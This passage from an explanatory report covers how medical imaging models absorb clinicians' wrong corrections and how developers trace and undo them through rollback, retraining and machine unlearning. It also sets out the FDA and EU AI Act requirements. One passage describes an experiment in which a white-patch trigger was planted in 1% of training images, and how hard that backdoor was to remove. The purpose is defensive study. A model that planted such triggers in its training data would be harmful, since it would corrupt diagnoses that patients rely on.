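| What she had seen, including the model's output, earlier scans and the patient's history | Judge whether anchoring or missing information caused the mistake |
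| Her reason, and the edition of any guideline she followed | Find every correction based on the same outdated rule |
| Which model version produced the output | Find corrections made while a faulty version was in use |
| Which datasets and model versions used the correction, and with what weight | Find the installed models to test |
| Later biopsies, scans and diagnoses | Separate confirmed errors from suspected ones |

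In the invented case at the start, records like these might show that the radiologist had dismissed 40 other small spots in the same part of the lung, that 25 of those patients had no later scan, and that every version of the model since the first retraining had used her labels. The developer could then ask another radiologist to read those 25 X-rays without seeing the first label. If the records held only the image and the word "normal", the developer would have to search the whole dataset.

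Clinicians may be reluctant to correct anything if their names are recorded, so a hospital could store a code instead of a name and restrict access to the list that links codes to people. Software can fill in most of the other fields, including the model version, the screens that were open and the time, so the radiologist only has to add a reason for important corrections.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

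The quickest way to reverse an absorbed error is to reinstall a version of the model trained before the wrong correction arrived. This completely removes the correction's effect on the parameters, along with everything else the model has learned since. In the example above, rolling back would repair the 12 broken cases but lose the 30 fixes.

Rollback leaves the wrong label in the stored data, so the next retraining would bring the error back unless the developer also corrects the label. Labels that clinicians produced while the faulty version was running need checking too, since they may have missed the same kind of nodule because the model didn't highlight it. If a language model uses saved notes, someone must delete the wrong note and any summary based on it.

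The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell patients and users about clinically meaningful differences. It makes sense to do the same after a rollback, because the withdrawn model may have given some patients wrong results.

### Retraining without the wrong corrections

Retraining from scratch on corrected data keeps the good updates. It also completely removes the influence of the wrong corrections if the developer knows all of them. Retraining works much less well when some wrong corrections remain in the data, and the result depends on whether the developer deletes the known errors or replaces them with the right labels.

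If 90 of 100 similar small nodules in the training data are wrongly labelled "normal", a model that learns this labelling rate gives the next such nodule a 10% probability of being abnormal.

| Wrong labels found | Nodule probability after deleting them | Nodule probability after relabelling them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 18% | 55% |
| 80% | 36% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Deleting 80% of the errors still leaves 18 wrong labels and only ten right ones, so the model still classifies these nodules as normal. Relabelling half of the errors instead is enough to change the classification. Deleting a case when a scan or biopsy has supplied the true answer wastes that information.

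In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested deletion when only some of the bad data was known. In one experiment, they added a small white patch to some training images and gave them all the same label. These bad images made up only 1% of the training data, but retraining without the known ones did not improve the model's answers on new images with the patch when fewer than 80% of the bad images were known. In another experiment, they swapped the labels on half the images in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. Retraining without the known errors helped more as the share of known errors increased.

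Clinicians' errors could resemble either kind. A radiologist who dismisses every spot next to a rib gives the model a consistent cue, as the patch did, while one who sometimes confuses two similar diseases gives no such cue. The known errors in the experiments were a random sample of all the errors, but a hospital mostly learns of errors in patients who later had a scan or became ill, so the errors it knows about are less representative.

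### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training cases from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, for cases where someone asks a company to delete their data. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five unlearning methods for removing the influence of wrong labels. One trains the model a little longer on the data without the wrongly labelled images. Another includes those images in the extra training but gives them random new labels, which breaks the link between the images and their old labels.

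Their most realistic test used 310,009 photographs of food, about 20% of them mislabelled.

| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.3% | none |
| Retraining without the flagged images | 74.2% | 422 minutes |
| Further training on the remaining images | 72.8% | 36 minutes |
| Further training with random labels on the flagged images | 73.1% | 41 minutes |
| Pushing the model away from the wrong labels, with no other data | 71.2% | 9 minutes |

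Random relabelling gave 62% of the improvement that retraining gave, in a tenth of the time. The researchers ran each method only once on this set, so the small differences between the better methods may be due to chance. On a smaller set with 100 categories, where half the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image, random relabelling came within about three points of retraining.

Santana and Cordeiro also gave three of the methods a list of between 25% and 100% of the wrong labels. Accuracy rose steadily as the list covered more of the wrong labels, and even a partial list improved it substantially. But these errors were random, and the remaining correct labels could help outweigh any errors left in the data. They did not test what happens when the list includes correct labels.

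Removing bad training data can also make a model less accurate. Santana and Cordeiro replaced 60% of the images in a ten-category set with pictures that belonged to none of the categories. Retraining without those pictures lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 91.0%. The model had apparently learned something useful from them despite their meaningless labels, and removing them left far fewer images to train on.

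One method in Goel and colleagues' study, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did work with a short list of errors. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the known bad images than for the rest. It removed the effect of the white patch with only 10% of the bad images known, but failed completely on the swapped categories. It also lowered accuracy on other images in the ten-category set by about 9 points. In images of lymph node tissue, where the question was whether cancer was present, the method again removed the patch's effect. So did a method that pushes the model away from known wrong labels, because on a yes-or-no question the only other answer is the right one. Goel and colleagues did not test clinicians' mistakes on these images.

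Other medical studies of unlearning had a different purpose.

- Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Análise de Desaprendizado de Máquina em Modelos de Classificação de Imagens Médicas*, report performance close to full retraining on three sets of medical images, but their aim was to remove private data.
- *To forget is to preserve* (2026) describes attempts to make a model that outlines structures in brain scans forget particular scans. Methods that directly reversed the training steps had little effect when brief and ruined the model's other results when continued.
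- *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) counts unlearning as successful only if the model no longer gives the stored label for the forgotten images. For a wrong yes-or-no label, that would produce the right answer. With several possible diagnoses, it could produce a different wrong one.

A developer who no longer has the training data could consider the method in *Subtract the Corruption* (2025). It trains a copy of the model on deliberately mislabelled cases, records how the parameters change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original:

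$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta-\alpha\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the change in the parameters and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to subtract. When the researchers applied this to models trained on two ordinary image sets, many of the first training examples to be classified differently looked mislabelled or ambiguous. The rest were unusual examples, which is worrying in medicine because cases of a rare disease are also unusual.

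For most image models, the sensible order is to roll back to the old version at once, search the records for related errors, relabel those cases and retrain. Unlearning is mainly useful when retraining would take weeks and the old version is too poor to reinstall. Whichever method the developer uses, the repaired model needs the same tests as any other update.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device generally requires a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission in advance for specified changes, such as retraining on new data. FDA slides describe these plans as optional, and the guidance on writing them is nonbinding. But once the agency has authorised a plan, departing from it can make the device illegal to sell.

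The current edition is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 edition spells out what the FDA wants to know about each step:

- **Data.** How will the manufacturer keep test data away from development, and how will it trace problems in the data?
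- **Testing.** Which high-risk subgroups will it test, and what results must the new version achieve?
- **Failure.** If the new version fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the change.
- **Release.** How will it monitor patients in different subgroups, and does it have criteria for rolling back?

When clinicians supply the reference standard, the agency asks how many there were, what qualifications they had, what information they saw and how the manufacturer combined their answers. These questions can apply to corrections used as training labels, because the guidance covers reference standards for both training and testing. But in the guidance's appendix, the agency doesn't ask for individual clinicians' error rates or for an audit of the clinicians whose corrections are used to retrain the model.

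The FDA may issue more guidance. In August 2026, it asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, and it classes much medical AI as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. That duty covers wrong corrections in a training set, but the article does not set an acceptable error rate.

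Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take measures against such feedback loops. This applies when a radiologist overlooks a nodule because the model no longer highlights it, and her report later becomes a training label. A mistake she makes independently of the model falls mainly under Article 10.

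These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, so it should apply to most medical devices.

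The Act may not require logs to be kept long enough to trace a wrong correction. INNOQ's *Article Browser* summarises Article 18 as requiring developers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Article 19 sets a minimum of only six months for automatically generated logs, although the period must also suit the system's purpose. The CT scan came after a year in the invented case and after almost four years in the real case of the 62-year-old man.

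Neither the Act's articles on data and feedback loops nor the FDA's questions require anyone to measure how often the correcting experts are wrong. Article 26 of the Act comes closest, by requiring a hospital to assign human oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Three well-qualified radiologists who all learned the same outdated rule could still meet that requirement, and a manufacturer could still fully describe their qualifications and voting procedure to the FDA.
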